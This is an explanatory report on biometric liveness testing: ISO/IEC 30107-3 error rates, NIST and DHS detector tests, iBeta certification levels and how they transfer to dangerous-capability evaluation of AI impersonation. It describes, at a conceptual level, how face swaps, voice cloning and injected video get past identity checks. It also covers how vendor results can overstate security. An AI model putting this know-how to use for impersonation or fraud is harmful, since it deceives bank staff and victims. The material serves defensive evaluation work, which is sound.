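# What biometric liveness testing teaches about evaluating real-time AI impersonation

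## Liveness tests and live AI impersonation

Liveness detection is the part of a biometric system that checks whether a face or voice comes from a living person who is present at the moment of capture. Banks, government agencies and employers use it when dealing with people they never meet. It originally targeted fairly crude fakes, such as a printed photo held up to a phone, a mask, or a recording played into a microphone. Biometric laboratories test a liveness detector by attacking it with a prepared collection of such fakes and counting how many it accepts.

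Generative AI has since produced fakes that can hold a conversation. Software can replace a person's face and voice with somebody else's during a video call, and newer models can generate the whole caller, including what they say, with no human performer. The verifier (the person or system deciding whether a caller is who they appear to be) may be a bank's software, or a finance clerk or recruiter with no special tools.

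AI developers already test their models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. For live impersonation, the biometric laboratories' methods are the obvious ones to borrow, since they come with standards, error rates and ratings of attacker effort. But the laboratories designed these methods to grade defences rather than attackers' tools, such as generative models.

### From camera to decision

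Suppose someone is opening a bank account from a phone. In the example workflow in *Identity Proofing Overview*, from the US standards agency NIST, the provider first collects identity evidence, such as a driving licence, then confirms that the document is authentic and checks its details against reliable records. The provider must then verify that the applicant is the document's rightful owner, usually with biometrics.

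The phone's camera captures the applicant's face. A liveness check estimates whether a living person is in front of the camera, and a matching algorithm compares the face with the portrait on the document. The order of these two steps varies between products. The system then uses the results to accept the applicant, refuse them, or pass the case to a human reviewer. A video interview with a trained agent works in much the same way, except that the agent does some of the checking by eye.

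Fakes enter this chain at two places:

face or voice → *presentation attack* → camera or microphone → *injection attack* → liveness check → match → decision

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a photo, a mask or a screen to a camera that is working normally. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces what the camera captured with a fake in the data stream. Carta (2025), who directs a biometric testing laboratory, explains in *Injection attack* that an attacker would prefer injection because a deepfake shown on a screen loses picture quality and good liveness systems easily recognise screens. Carta also marks seven more points of attack further along the processing chain, such as the match score and the stored reference, which an attacker could alter. Attacks at those points are ordinary computer intrusion and don't require imitating anyone.

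A face match is weak protection against a deepfake of the account holder, because the fake imitates the face on file, and a better imitation should score higher. *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allows a face comparison algorithm to confuse two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. That limit is strict enough for strangers who present their own faces, but NIST warns that a biometric comparison does not prevent injected fakes. Liveness checks help more, because the attacker must both get the fake into the stream and make it pass the check, though NIST considers even that insufficient to stop every such attack. The 2025 revision of the guidelines added controls against injection and forged media.

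### Watching the caller and asking the caller

Passive detection means looking for signs of a fake without asking the caller to do anything. NIST tells providers to train their agents to notice long delays, audio that is out of sync with the video, and skin tone or resolution that varies across the image. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not quite match the speech, or a cough was heard but not seen. Software can run the same kind of check throughout a call. McConvey's *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (2026) names several vendors that now sell this.

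Challenge-response means asking the caller for an unpredictable action and judging the response. NIST requires random cues when a human agent conducts a remote session, for example asking the applicant to move or to pass an object between the camera and their face. Hong Kong's police similarly advise the public to ask for specific gestures, switch to another language, or use a secret code word agreed in advance, according to IFEC (2025), the city's investor education body.

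Unlike a gesture, which tests the picture, a code word tests what the caller knows, so it works even against a flawless picture. But people must arrange a code word beforehand, whereas anyone can ask a stranger for a gesture.

Judging a gesture also requires two separate checks, one for whether the requested action appears in the response (compliance) and one for whether the image still looks real during the action. A prerecorded video fails on compliance, but a human performer behind a live face swap can easily hear the request and turn their head, so the verifier has to rely on the turn visibly damaging the fake. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists combined active and passive detection among the measures against video injection, which makes sense given how different these failures are.

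### Someone there, a true stream, the right person

Much confusion about "liveness" comes from treating three questions as one. Is a living person there? Is the stream authentic, in the sense that the verifier receives what the camera and microphone picked up? And is this the person they claim to be? The answers come apart in ordinary cases:

| What the verifier receives | Someone there, live? | Stream authentic? | The claimed person? |
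|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user on a plain webcam | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine user with a beauty filter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thief showing their own face and a stolen licence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photo of the target held up to the camera | No, only paper | Yes | No |
| Old recording of the target, injected | No | No | No |
| Impostor performing behind an injected face swap | Yes | No | No |
| Fully generated caller, injected | No | No | No |

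A perfect matcher and a perfect liveness detector could both pass an impostor using a face swap, because the face matches and a live person is present. Only a check on the video stream, or on something the real person knows or holds, addresses the impersonation. Relying on stream checks alone is a problem, though, because a strict one would also reject an honest user with a beauty filter on.

### Kinds of live impersonation

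Face-swap software finds the performer's face in each video frame, redraws it as the target's with the same pose and expression, and blends the result back into the performer's own head and surroundings. *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022) describes this general design and notes that about 15 frames per second is often enough to seem live on a video call. Facial reenactment instead animates a picture of the target, driven by the performer's movements, speech or text. It can work from a single image, whereas a common face-swapping framework of that period typically needed about 4,000 varied ones. Mittal and colleagues judged reenactment far more fragile when something unexpected happened on the call. Their judgement concerns older tools, and the data requirements in particular go out of date quickly.

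Voice conversion is roughly the audio equivalent of a face swap. As the performer talks, the software changes the voice into the target's while keeping the words and, more or less, the timing. In a related technique, voice cloning from text, someone types a line and the system reads it aloud in the target's voice. On a phone call, an impersonator has only the voice to disguise. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that cloned a voice from three seconds of reference audio.

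In puppeteered impersonation, a human impostor acts live behind any of these. With a fully generated caller, a model replaces the actor, taking in what the other party says and generating the reply, the voice and the face. Regardless of quality, this changes the economics of fraud, because the number of simultaneous calls no longer depends on how many people are willing to act as impostors.

The older idea of liveness fails against puppeteered impersonation because a living person is controlling the fake face. The performer blinks, breathes, turns when asked and answers sensibly after a natural pause, and much of that comes through the swap. A detector that reports a living person is therefore correct, but that person is not the one named on the call. Mittal and colleagues define the problem as one in which the impostor is present and acting live, and they distinguish their method from liveness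 detection for that reason. Some commercial products sold as liveness tests do catch face swaps, but they do so by detecting signs of an altered stream, such as rendering errors or a virtual camera.

### The Hong Kong video meeting

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It invited the employee to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. Everyone else at the meeting was fake. The employee had been suspicious at first but put the doubts aside and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported. Arup later confirmed "that fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

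The police account is evidence against the common claim that this case proves live deepfakes can sustain a business meeting. Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan told reporters that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and that there was no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The security secretary repeated this to the legislature in June 2024, in the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*. Police believed that the fraudsters had built the footage from public video and audio of the executive. The fraudsters gave the instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message.

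The loss and the use of synthetic voices and images are established. Investigators concluded that the meeting was a playback, but no trial has tested this. Almost two years after the fraud, the law firm Saunders wrote that police had announced no arrests. The investigators' conclusion is still the best evidence available, so the Arup fraud is a weak data point about live generation.

The case is much better evidence of what happens when nobody challenges the caller. A recording cannot respond to a request to turn its head or a question about last week's budget, but these checks only help if someone uses them. Chan observed in The Standard that such scammers usually say they are very busy and leave right after giving instructions, so the victim never asks.

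Other Hong Kong cases are just as mixed. In May 2024 an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with someone posing as the boss, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. Police again believed that the fraudster had played altered footage. An earlier case was closer to what biometric laboratories test. Police arrested nine people in a syndicate suspected of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The sum involved was HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup loss. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the most technical attack does the most damage. A dating-fraud operation that police dismantled in October 2024 involved more than HK$360 million and 27 arrests, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, which mentions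 deepfakes but doesn't specify whether any were live.

### The FBI's count of AI-related complaints

For 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center separately counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with reported losses of $893,346,472. These made up about 2% of all complaints it received that year and about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related total, far more than the categories closer to impersonation. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect payments, led to 135 AI-related complaints and $30 million in losses. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice.

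None of these numbers measures live impersonation. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, so chatbot-written messages count alongside a cloned voice on the phone. A victim who never suspected AI had no reason to mention it, and the FBI thinks many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, so more convincing fakes are less likely to appear in the statistics. Complaint data can show that a problem exists and roughly where the money goes, but developers cannot use it to determine whether a particular new model would make things worse.

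### Grading the defence and grading the attacker

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause, or help someone cause, a specified serious harm. For impersonation, the harm might be persuading bank staff to release money to a stranger. Evaluators usually want to measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker does with the new system than with what was already available.

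Let *p(a, d)* be the share of attempts in which attack *a* gets past defence *d*. A liveness laboratory runs a fixed collection of attacks against one product and grades it well if *p* stays low. A capability evaluation has to do the reverse, keeping a set of defences fixed and varying the attacker. Its result for each defence is *p(new, d) − p(old, d)*, where "old" stands for the tools attackers already had.

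Suppose an untrained clerk accepts 60% of calls made with older face-swap software and 65% of calls made with a new model. A clerk who issues a random challenge accepts 5% of the older fakes and 40% of the new ones. A laboratory that tested the challenge only against older attacks would correctly report that it stops 95% of them, but this result would not show how well the challenge works against the new model. An evaluator who tested the new model only on the untrained clerk would find five percentage points of uplift and might call it minor. With the challenge in place, the uplift is 35 points, because the model's main effect is to defeat a defence that used to work.

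What a test holds fixed also determines the direction of its errors over time. A test with a frozen set of attacks increasingly overstates how well defences work, because real attackers move on to newer generators. If the defences are frozen instead, the test makes generators look more dangerous than they are once real verifiers have improved. But when the people playing the attacker give up early, both kinds of test understate the risk, so a weak liveness product passes and a dangerous model looks harmless.

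## The ISO/IEC 30107-3 test and its error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for measuring how often fakes get past a biometric liveness detector. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it. The second edition, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), replaced one from 2017. It defines the error rates and explains how to run a test and report the results. It applies to biometric systems in general, and many of its examples concern fake fingerprints.

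### Running a test

Suppose a laboratory is testing the app that a bank uses to open accounts. It first chooses the target of evaluation, which is the part of the app under test. This can be the detector alone, the capture subsystem (the camera and the software that takes the picture), or the full system, which also includes the identity match. The choice affects the result because a mask might get past the detector but fail against the full system if it doesn't look enough like the account holder.

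The laboratory then chooses its attack species. A species is a class of fakes made by the same method but imitating different people, such as silicone masks of 20 people made from one recipe. Several copies of one person's mask form a series within the species. Testing masks of many people shows whether a weakness extends beyond one face, though differences between people also add variation to the results. Similarly, one face-swap program applied to 20 targets would make a species, and a substantially different program would make another.

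Nobody has a complete list of species to sample from. For fingerprints alone, ISO/IEC estimates that varying the material, thickness, moisture and other properties yields tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to new materials. The laboratory therefore has to choose which species to test, and its result describes only those.

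For each species, the laboratory makes several individual fakes, which the standard calls instruments. Two masks made from the same recipe can differ in how well they work, and a more practiced tester may get far more fakes accepted. When there is no model of attacker skill, ISO/IEC considers it reasonable for a security evaluation to assume the worst case, in which the attacker always uses the best possible fake.

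Testers then present the fakes to the system, usually many times each, and volunteers use it normally. The volunteers should include people with little training or skill, because the standard counts every good-faith attempt as a bona fide presentation. The laboratory reports the errors separately for each species.

The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't sort attacks by difficulty, so laboratories set their own thresholds and levels, as the liveness vendor Paravision explains in *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*. A claim that a product "was tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" therefore describes how the product was measured but not how well it did. The standard also covers only attacks at the capture device, which include a deepfake held up to the camera on a tablet but not the same deepfake injected into the video feed behind the camera.

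### What the error rates count

The basic rates are all simple proportions:

| Rate | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| APCER, attack presentation classification error rate | Fakes that the detector classes as genuine | All presentations of one species |
| BPCER, bona fide presentation classification error rate | Genuine presentations that the detector classes as attacks | All genuine presentations |
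| APNRR, attack presentation non-response rate | Fakes that get no response | All presentations of one species |
| BPNRR, bona fide presentation non-response rate | Genuine presentations that get no response | All genuine presentations |
| IAPAR, impostor attack presentation accept rate | Impostor attacks that the full system accepts | All impostor attacks of one species |

If *n* presentations of species *s* produce *e* errors, then APCER(*s*) = *e*/*n*. Two further measures build on these proportions:

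APCER at a given attack potential = the highest APCER(*s*) among the species within that attack potential

RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR, both at the same decision threshold

Attack potential is a rating of what an attack requires, such as skill and resources. The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of genuine users that the full system rejects. The relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) is new in the 2023 edition.

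IAPAR can be much lower than APCER. If 27 of 150 masks pass the liveness check but only nine of those also match the account holder's face, APCER is 18% and IAPAR is 6%. A good face swap would narrow this gap by matching the account holder's face more often. Testing the liveness detector alone may therefore overstate the risk to the full system when the masks are poor likenesses, and it would miss when a generator gets better at reproducing a face.

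Testers have to decide how to count non-responses. In NIST's test of face detectors, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) counted every failure to process an image as a detected attack. This seems sensible for a bank that refuses anyone whose picture it can't process, but it also gives a detector credit for catching fakes that make it crash. If 30 of 150 fakes get no response and six of the other 120 pass, APCER is 4% under this rule and 5% if the tester leaves out the non-responses.

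Most detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. In NIST's test, a higher score meant that the detector was more confident of an attack. With threshold *T*, the two main errors are:

BPCER(*T*) = share of genuine presentations scoring *T* or more

APCER(*T*) = share of attack presentations scoring below *T*

Lowering *T* catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine users. A detector that flags everybody has an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%, so an APCER alone is nearly meaningless. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an airport would limit BPCER at a gate with many travellers and few impostors, whereas a bank protecting accounts might limit APCER and accept more false alarms.

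RIAPAR adds the full system's IAPAR and FRR. A system that refuses everyone has an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 100%, so its RIAPAR is 100%. A system that accepts everyone, or accepts half of all callers by coin toss, also scores 100%. A useful system must score well below that. The sum counts an accepted impostor and a rejected customer as equally bad. Few banks would agree with that, and other evaluations weight the errors by cost instead.

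### Pooled rates and the worst species

Suppose the laboratory presents three species 150 times each:

| Species | Presentations | Fakes accepted | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Photo on a screen | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 150 | 27 | 18% |
| All three pooled | 450 | 30 | 6.7% |

If all three species fall within the same attack potential, the standard's figure for that attack potential is 18%. The pooled rate of 6.7% only describes an attacker who picks a species at random, and a real attacker who learns that masks work will keep using them. The pooled rate is also easy to lower without improving the product. Adding three more kinds of printed photo, each with no errors in 150 presentations, would halve it to 3.3%, while the worst-species rate would stay at 18%.

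ISO/IEC gives a starker example with ten species. One system detects every fake from nine species and none from the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of each species. The 90% system is worse for security, since anyone who discovers the tenth species can get in every time. It would be better only if something else kept attackers from using that species. That is hard to count on with generative models, because attackers can use any public model.

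### What zero errors can prove

The printed photos never got through, but that doesn't make their true APCER zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in 150 is (1 − *p*)^150. At *p* = 2% this is just under 5%. Solving for exactly 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%

After 150 trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2% at 95% confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of error-free trials. To bring it below 1%, the laboratory would need 299 independent trials without an error. It would need that many for each species so, as ISO/IEC notes, the number of presentations grows in proportion to the number of species.

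The weak point is the assumption that the presentations are independent. Suppose the 150 presentations came from ten people's photos, each shown 15 times. If a given photo either always works or never does, the 14 repeats add no information, and the laboratory effectively has ten trials. With zero errors in ten trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 26%.

Real tests fall in between. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per photo and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With *m* = 15 and *ρ* = 0.2, the 150 trials carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 7%. Readers can't see this from the total number of presentations alone, so a report should also give the number of fakes and the number of people they imitate.

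None of these limits applies to a species that the laboratory didn't test, so a detector that rejected every photo in testing might still accept every mask.

### NIST's test of passive detectors

In a large independent comparison run by NIST, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 algorithms that 45 developers submitted in January and February 2023. The comparison is now out of date as a guide to products, but it clearly shows how much results depend on the attack species. The test used about 20,000 attack presentations and 21,000 genuine ones, mostly still images. NIST kept the images secret from the developers, but all nine categories of attack were publicly known. Some attacks were meant to impersonate another person and others to avoid recognition.

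All the algorithms were passive and worked on existing pictures. The test had no challenges, special sensors or injection attacks.

NIST described in public only those attacks that several developers could detect well. It reported the others by number. With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of genuine images, the impersonation results for the best algorithm on each attack, and for one strong algorithm from the vendor ID R&D, were:

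| Attack | Images | Lowest APCER of any algorithm | APCER of ID R&D's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or screen, edges visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 42% |

ID R&D's algorithm missed 42% of attacks from two species, so a buyer who saw only the first row would wrongly think it was flawless. A stricter threshold could have caught more type 4 attacks, but cutting misses to 1% would have meant flagging 39.5% of genuine images. No algorithm reached 1% for this attack while flagging fewer than 20% of genuine images.

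Error rates rose for every algorithm on the zoomed photos, where the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were out of view. Some detectors were probably reacting to the frame around the fake more than to the face itself. An injected deepfake has no such frame, so good results against held-up photos are weak evidence that a detector will catch injected video.

Even a test of this size can produce an error rate of zero when the true rate is higher. For the silicone masks, NIST reported the best result as "0 ± 0" and calculated the margin by repeatedly resampling the test scores. Resampling scores that contain no errors always gives zero errors, so the margin had to be zero too. By the calculation above, 207 trials without an error are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, or more if the masks covered only a few faces.

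When NIST added up the scores of four of the more accurate detection algorithms, the combination beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation attack. This suggests that the algorithms made different errors, so an evaluator measuring what a generator can defeat should test it against more than one detector.

### Homeland Security's tests with phones and volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 21 commercial liveness systems in 2024 in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, 661 volunteers took selfies on iPhones and Android phones. Six "active" systems ran their full capture process live with these users, while 15 passive systems analyzed pictures the testers had already collected. Biometric Update's *Facephi touts 'exceptional results' on RIVTD face liveness detection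 test* reported that the attacks included printouts, images and video on screens, and paper masks.

The department wanted systems set up for a BPCER of 1%, and its benchmark was below 3% for both APCER and BPCER. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. But none of the active systems met the BPCER benchmark for genuine users, with rates from 3.5% to 58.6%. Nine of the 15 passive systems met it.

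Error rates on attacks varied just as widely. One system missed 88% of screen and printout attacks, while the median miss rate was 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The active systems also wrongly rejected 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. An overall BPCER can hide a high error rate for one group of users, just as a pooled APCER can hide a high error rate for one attack species.

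A follow-up in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, tested six active and 12 passive systems, and its results were no more uniform. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of the passive systems met the threshold for catching attacks, although eight met the threshold for genuine users. Three of the six active systems met at least the attack threshold.

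"Active" here meant that the system controlled the live capture. The active system with the best results against attacks, from the vendor Identy.io, asks users for no gestures, so these results don't show that challenge-response works better.

Lighting alone can change a product's ranking. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive detectors on genuine pictures of 634 volunteers, taken with three phone models. The vendors had set their products to a BPCER of 1%. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone. Four did when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in near darkness.

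One detector rejected no genuine users in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on an iPhone and 4% on a Samsung. For a typical detector, the researchers' statistical model predicts a BPCER of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The researchers didn't test attacks, so the study can't show whether detectors also accept more fakes in low light.

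### The zeros that vendors publish

In contrast to this spread, vendors' announcements tend to report error rates of zero. The press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) also cites earlier tests at iBeta, an accredited private laboratory, with an APCER and a BPCER of 0%. Paravision reports the same rates from iBeta. FaceTec (2025) lists an APCER of 0% for masks in testing by a different laboratory, but for genuine users it states only "BPCER met".

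The same companies' results in the Homeland Security tests show how far such a zero carries over:

| Vendor | Test | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | iBeta, Level 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Paravision | Homeland Security, 2024 | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Paravision | Homeland Security, 2025 | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Identy.io | iBeta, Levels 1 and 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Identy.io | Homeland Security, 2025 | 0% | 3.4% on Android, 6% on iPhone |
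| Idemia | Homeland Security, 2024 | 0% | 3.5% or more |
| Idemia | Homeland Security, 2025 | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Paravision's 2024 figures come from a company announcement, which Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T's liveness detection demo* summarises. Both the products and the attacks may have changed between tests, so the table can't show what caused any difference in results. It does show that a zero in one test doesn't guarantee a zero in the next. Identy.io scored zero again in a harder test, but its iPhone version narrowly missed the 5% threshold for genuine users.

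Paravision explains that iBeta's pass mark for APCER is 0% and that the laboratory publishes only the names of products that pass. Every product on that list therefore has a zero, however widely the whole field might vary, so the identical scores are no reason to suspect cheating. The Homeland Security tests published everyone's results under aliases that vendors could choose to reveal. Companies with poor scores have little reason to reveal theirs, so the results that can be matched to a vendor are still somewhat selected. Paravision has a commercial interest in this comparison, because it supplied the one passive system that met the attack threshold in 2025.

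The thresholds for genuine users differ as well. According to Paravision, iBeta's limit for BPCER is often 15%, and many vendors don't publish their own rate. A product allowed to reject up to 15% of genuine users can screen everyone much more strictly than one that aims for 1%. Some vendors didn't need this leeway, at least on iBeta's volunteers. For the rest, a buyer who sees only a low APCER can't tell how much of it came from good detection and how much from rejecting genuine users.

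The choice of attacks matters at least as much. ID R&D's algorithm missed 42% of two attack types in NIST's test. Yet the company had one of the two passive systems that stopped every attack in Homeland Security's 2024 test, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. The company may have improved its software between the two tests, but both results could also be accurate for the same product. ISO/IEC cautions that error rates from similar tests may not be comparable, and that another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them.

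Buyers can also undo a good test result after installing a detector. Nearly everyone who uses a bank's app is genuine, so the bank hears far more from wrongly rejected customers than from impostors. Howard and colleagues warn that this may push operators to loosen the threshold of a detector that struggles in poor light. The looser threshold also applies in good light, so the detector misses attacks it would have caught in the laboratory.

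## Rating attackers by time, skill and equipment

Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, a laboratory reports the worst species within each attack potential, so someone first has to decide how demanding each attack is. Security evaluators already had a method, which they use on products such as smart cards. They add up points for the time, skill and equipment an attack needs. Sellers of liveness products more often quote a level, such as "Level 2", which is cruder and causes much confusion.

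### How evaluators score an attack

The method comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. The Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, lists five factors:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the product, from public information to the developer's secrets
- opportunity, meaning how much access to the product the attack needs
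- equipment

An attack on a biometric system also depends on a sixth factor, access to the victim's biometric data. An attacker may only need to open a social media page to get an image of a face, but an iris pattern is much harder to get.

Evaluators rate a product by the easiest attack that works against it. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, gives these bands for smart cards:

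| Attack potential the card resists | Points for the easiest successful attack |
|---|---|
| High | 31 or more |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21 to 24 |
| Basic | 16 to 20 |
| None (no rating) | 15 or fewer |

If the easiest way to break a card scores 22 points, the card counts as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers. These numbers are specific to smart cards. The general manual has its own points tables and five categories. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's defence procurement agency, FMV, lists the categories as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

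The smart-card method also scores two phases separately, whereas the general manual combines them, as GlobalPlatform points out. The identification phase covers finding the attack and making it work once, and the exploitation phase covers repeating it on another target. This split suits impersonation well because the people who build face-swap tools do most of the work of identification, and fraudsters only have to repeat the attack.

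ISO/IEC 19989 adapts the Common Criteria to biometrics. Its third part, which covers fakes, distinguishes two kinds of testing (ISO, 2020). Functional tests count errors on known fakes, much as in ISO/IEC 30107-3. In penetration tests, evaluators look for weaknesses in the particular product and must create their own fakes. They then rate any weakness they find by attack potential.

The assurance level a developer is seeking determines how difficult the attacks are that evaluators must test. Under the Common Criteria manual, evaluators at one of the higher levels should test attacks that need up to Moderate potential. If they find a harder attack, they report it as a residual vulnerability, but they don't have to search for one. A certificate at that level therefore doesn't rule out an attack by someone better equipped.

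### Levels that ISO did not set

Buyers of liveness products rarely see an attack potential score. They usually see a level, which vendors often wrongly attribute to ISO. Biometric Update's *Yoti passes iBeta Level 2 presentation attack detection test* called Level 2 "the highest level in the standard". Even *PAD Testing* (2022), a leaflet from the testing laboratory iBeta, makes this mistake when it states that ISO 30107 establishes two main levels.

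The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard has no levels. *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, an explainer by the vendor VU Security, calls the belief that it does the most repeated mistake in the industry. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD standards in competition against spoof attacks, not each other*, the levels originated in a NIST document, where Stephanie Schuckers of Clarkson University and Elaine Newton described three degrees of attack sophistication. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, adopted the levels for its certification programme, and iBeta based its own levels on a similar idea.

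The mistake matters because a buyer who thinks that ISO set the levels may assume they mean the same thing everywhere. Idiap (2025), a Swiss research institute, defines a Level A fake as one that someone can make within a day without sophisticated equipment or much expertise. A Level B fake may take one to three days and some technical skill. iBeta instead limits the testing time and the cost of materials:

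| iBeta level | Testing time per species | Materials per species | Typical fakes | Highest APCER allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 hours | $30 | Photos, paper masks, short videos on a screen | 0% |
| 2 | 24 hours | $300 | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation | 1% |
| 3 | 56 hours | Masks costing thousands of dollars | Custom-made, hyper-realistic masks | 5% for each species |

The times come from iBeta's letters confirming individual results at Level 1 (iBeta, 2025), Level 2 (iBeta, 2025) and Level 3 (iBeta, 2026), the last issued to the vendor Yoti. The cost limits and the first two pass marks come from the 2022 leaflet, whose Level 2 mark is slightly more lenient than the flat 0% that Paravision describes. The Level 3 pass mark comes from a sponsored article, Biometric Update's *Yoti's passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3*. The article mentions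 up to 20 attempts per species, so a 5% limit would let one fake through. The Level 3 letter records 150 attempts per species, so as many as seven could get through. Yoti's product stopped all 450 fakes across three species.

At all three levels, iBeta copies the faces of cooperative volunteers, who provide any photos or other samples the testers want. iBeta thus assumes that an attacker can get the victim's data without effort. This is reasonable if the victim is a chief executive with hours of video online, but it overstates the threat from a mask if nobody has measured the victim's head.

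### FIDO's pass marks and NIST's requirement

In the early-2022 edition of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, Levels 1 and 2 used the same test and differed only in the pass mark, whereas iBeta's Level 2 used better fakes than its Level 1. A product reached FIDO's Level 1 if its IAPAR was no more than 15%, and Level 2 if it was no more than 7%. iBeta's leaflet describes the FIDO test as 2,100 presentations of 14 species, six of them easy to make (Level A) and eight harder (Level B).

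FIDO's 15% pass mark is laxer than iBeta's 0% in that a system could let in 22 of 150 masks and still pass. But FIDO tested the whole system and also required it to reject no more than about 5% of genuine users. The revision history in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) shows that a 2018 draft was looser still, letting an individual attack species succeed almost half the time. In 2022 the alliance began replacing these levels with a framework called BioLevels.

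The second draft of NIST's SP 800-63A-4, the identity proofing volume of its guidelines, set a single threshold by requiring providers that compare biometrics remotely to use presentation attack detection with an IAPAR below 15%. FaceTec, which sells liveness software, objected that 15% was too high and that the requirement did not mention ISO 30107-3. The company has an obvious interest in stricter rules, but its second objection is a good one. Without a rule on which attacks to use, a product could meet any threshold if it were tested against nothing harder than printed photos.

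Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the final SP 800-63-4 includes requirements on detecting injection attacks. A Level 3 letter from iBeta is no evidence that a product meets those requirements, because iBeta's levels cover only presentation attacks.

### Building to the test

Once a laboratory publishes its levels, vendors can design products that stop the fakes in the test and little else. In 2021, FIDO's programme prescribed 10 of its 12 types of fake. Gail Audette, then biometrics project manager at iBeta, which ran a rival programme, warned that year in Biometric Update's *Biometric PAD testing benefits from government certification and level playing field* that vendors would build systems to stop exactly those attacks and attackers would learn to use others.

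iBeta's answer is a "readiness review", in which the laboratory studies each product and decides which species to use. Clients can't choose them. This helps, but only partly. The budget and the typical fakes for each level are public, so a vendor can still prepare for the general kind of attack. Yoti spent 18 months rebuilding its detector to withstand attacks of Level 3 difficulty. That is a good outcome if the new detector recognises masks in general, and a poor one if it has learned some quirk of the masks that laboratories buy. The confirmation letter reads the same either way.

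Retries give vendors more help. After a failure, iBeta allows two further attempts at the readiness review and one at the main test, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one fake in 1,000. If the trials are independent, it has a 41% chance of getting through Level 1's 900 presentations without an error:

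0.999^900 ≈ 0.41

A second attempt raises its chance of passing at least once to 65%, even if the vendor changes nothing in between. Most vendors would presumably try to fix the fault first, but the published result doesn't include the number of attempts.

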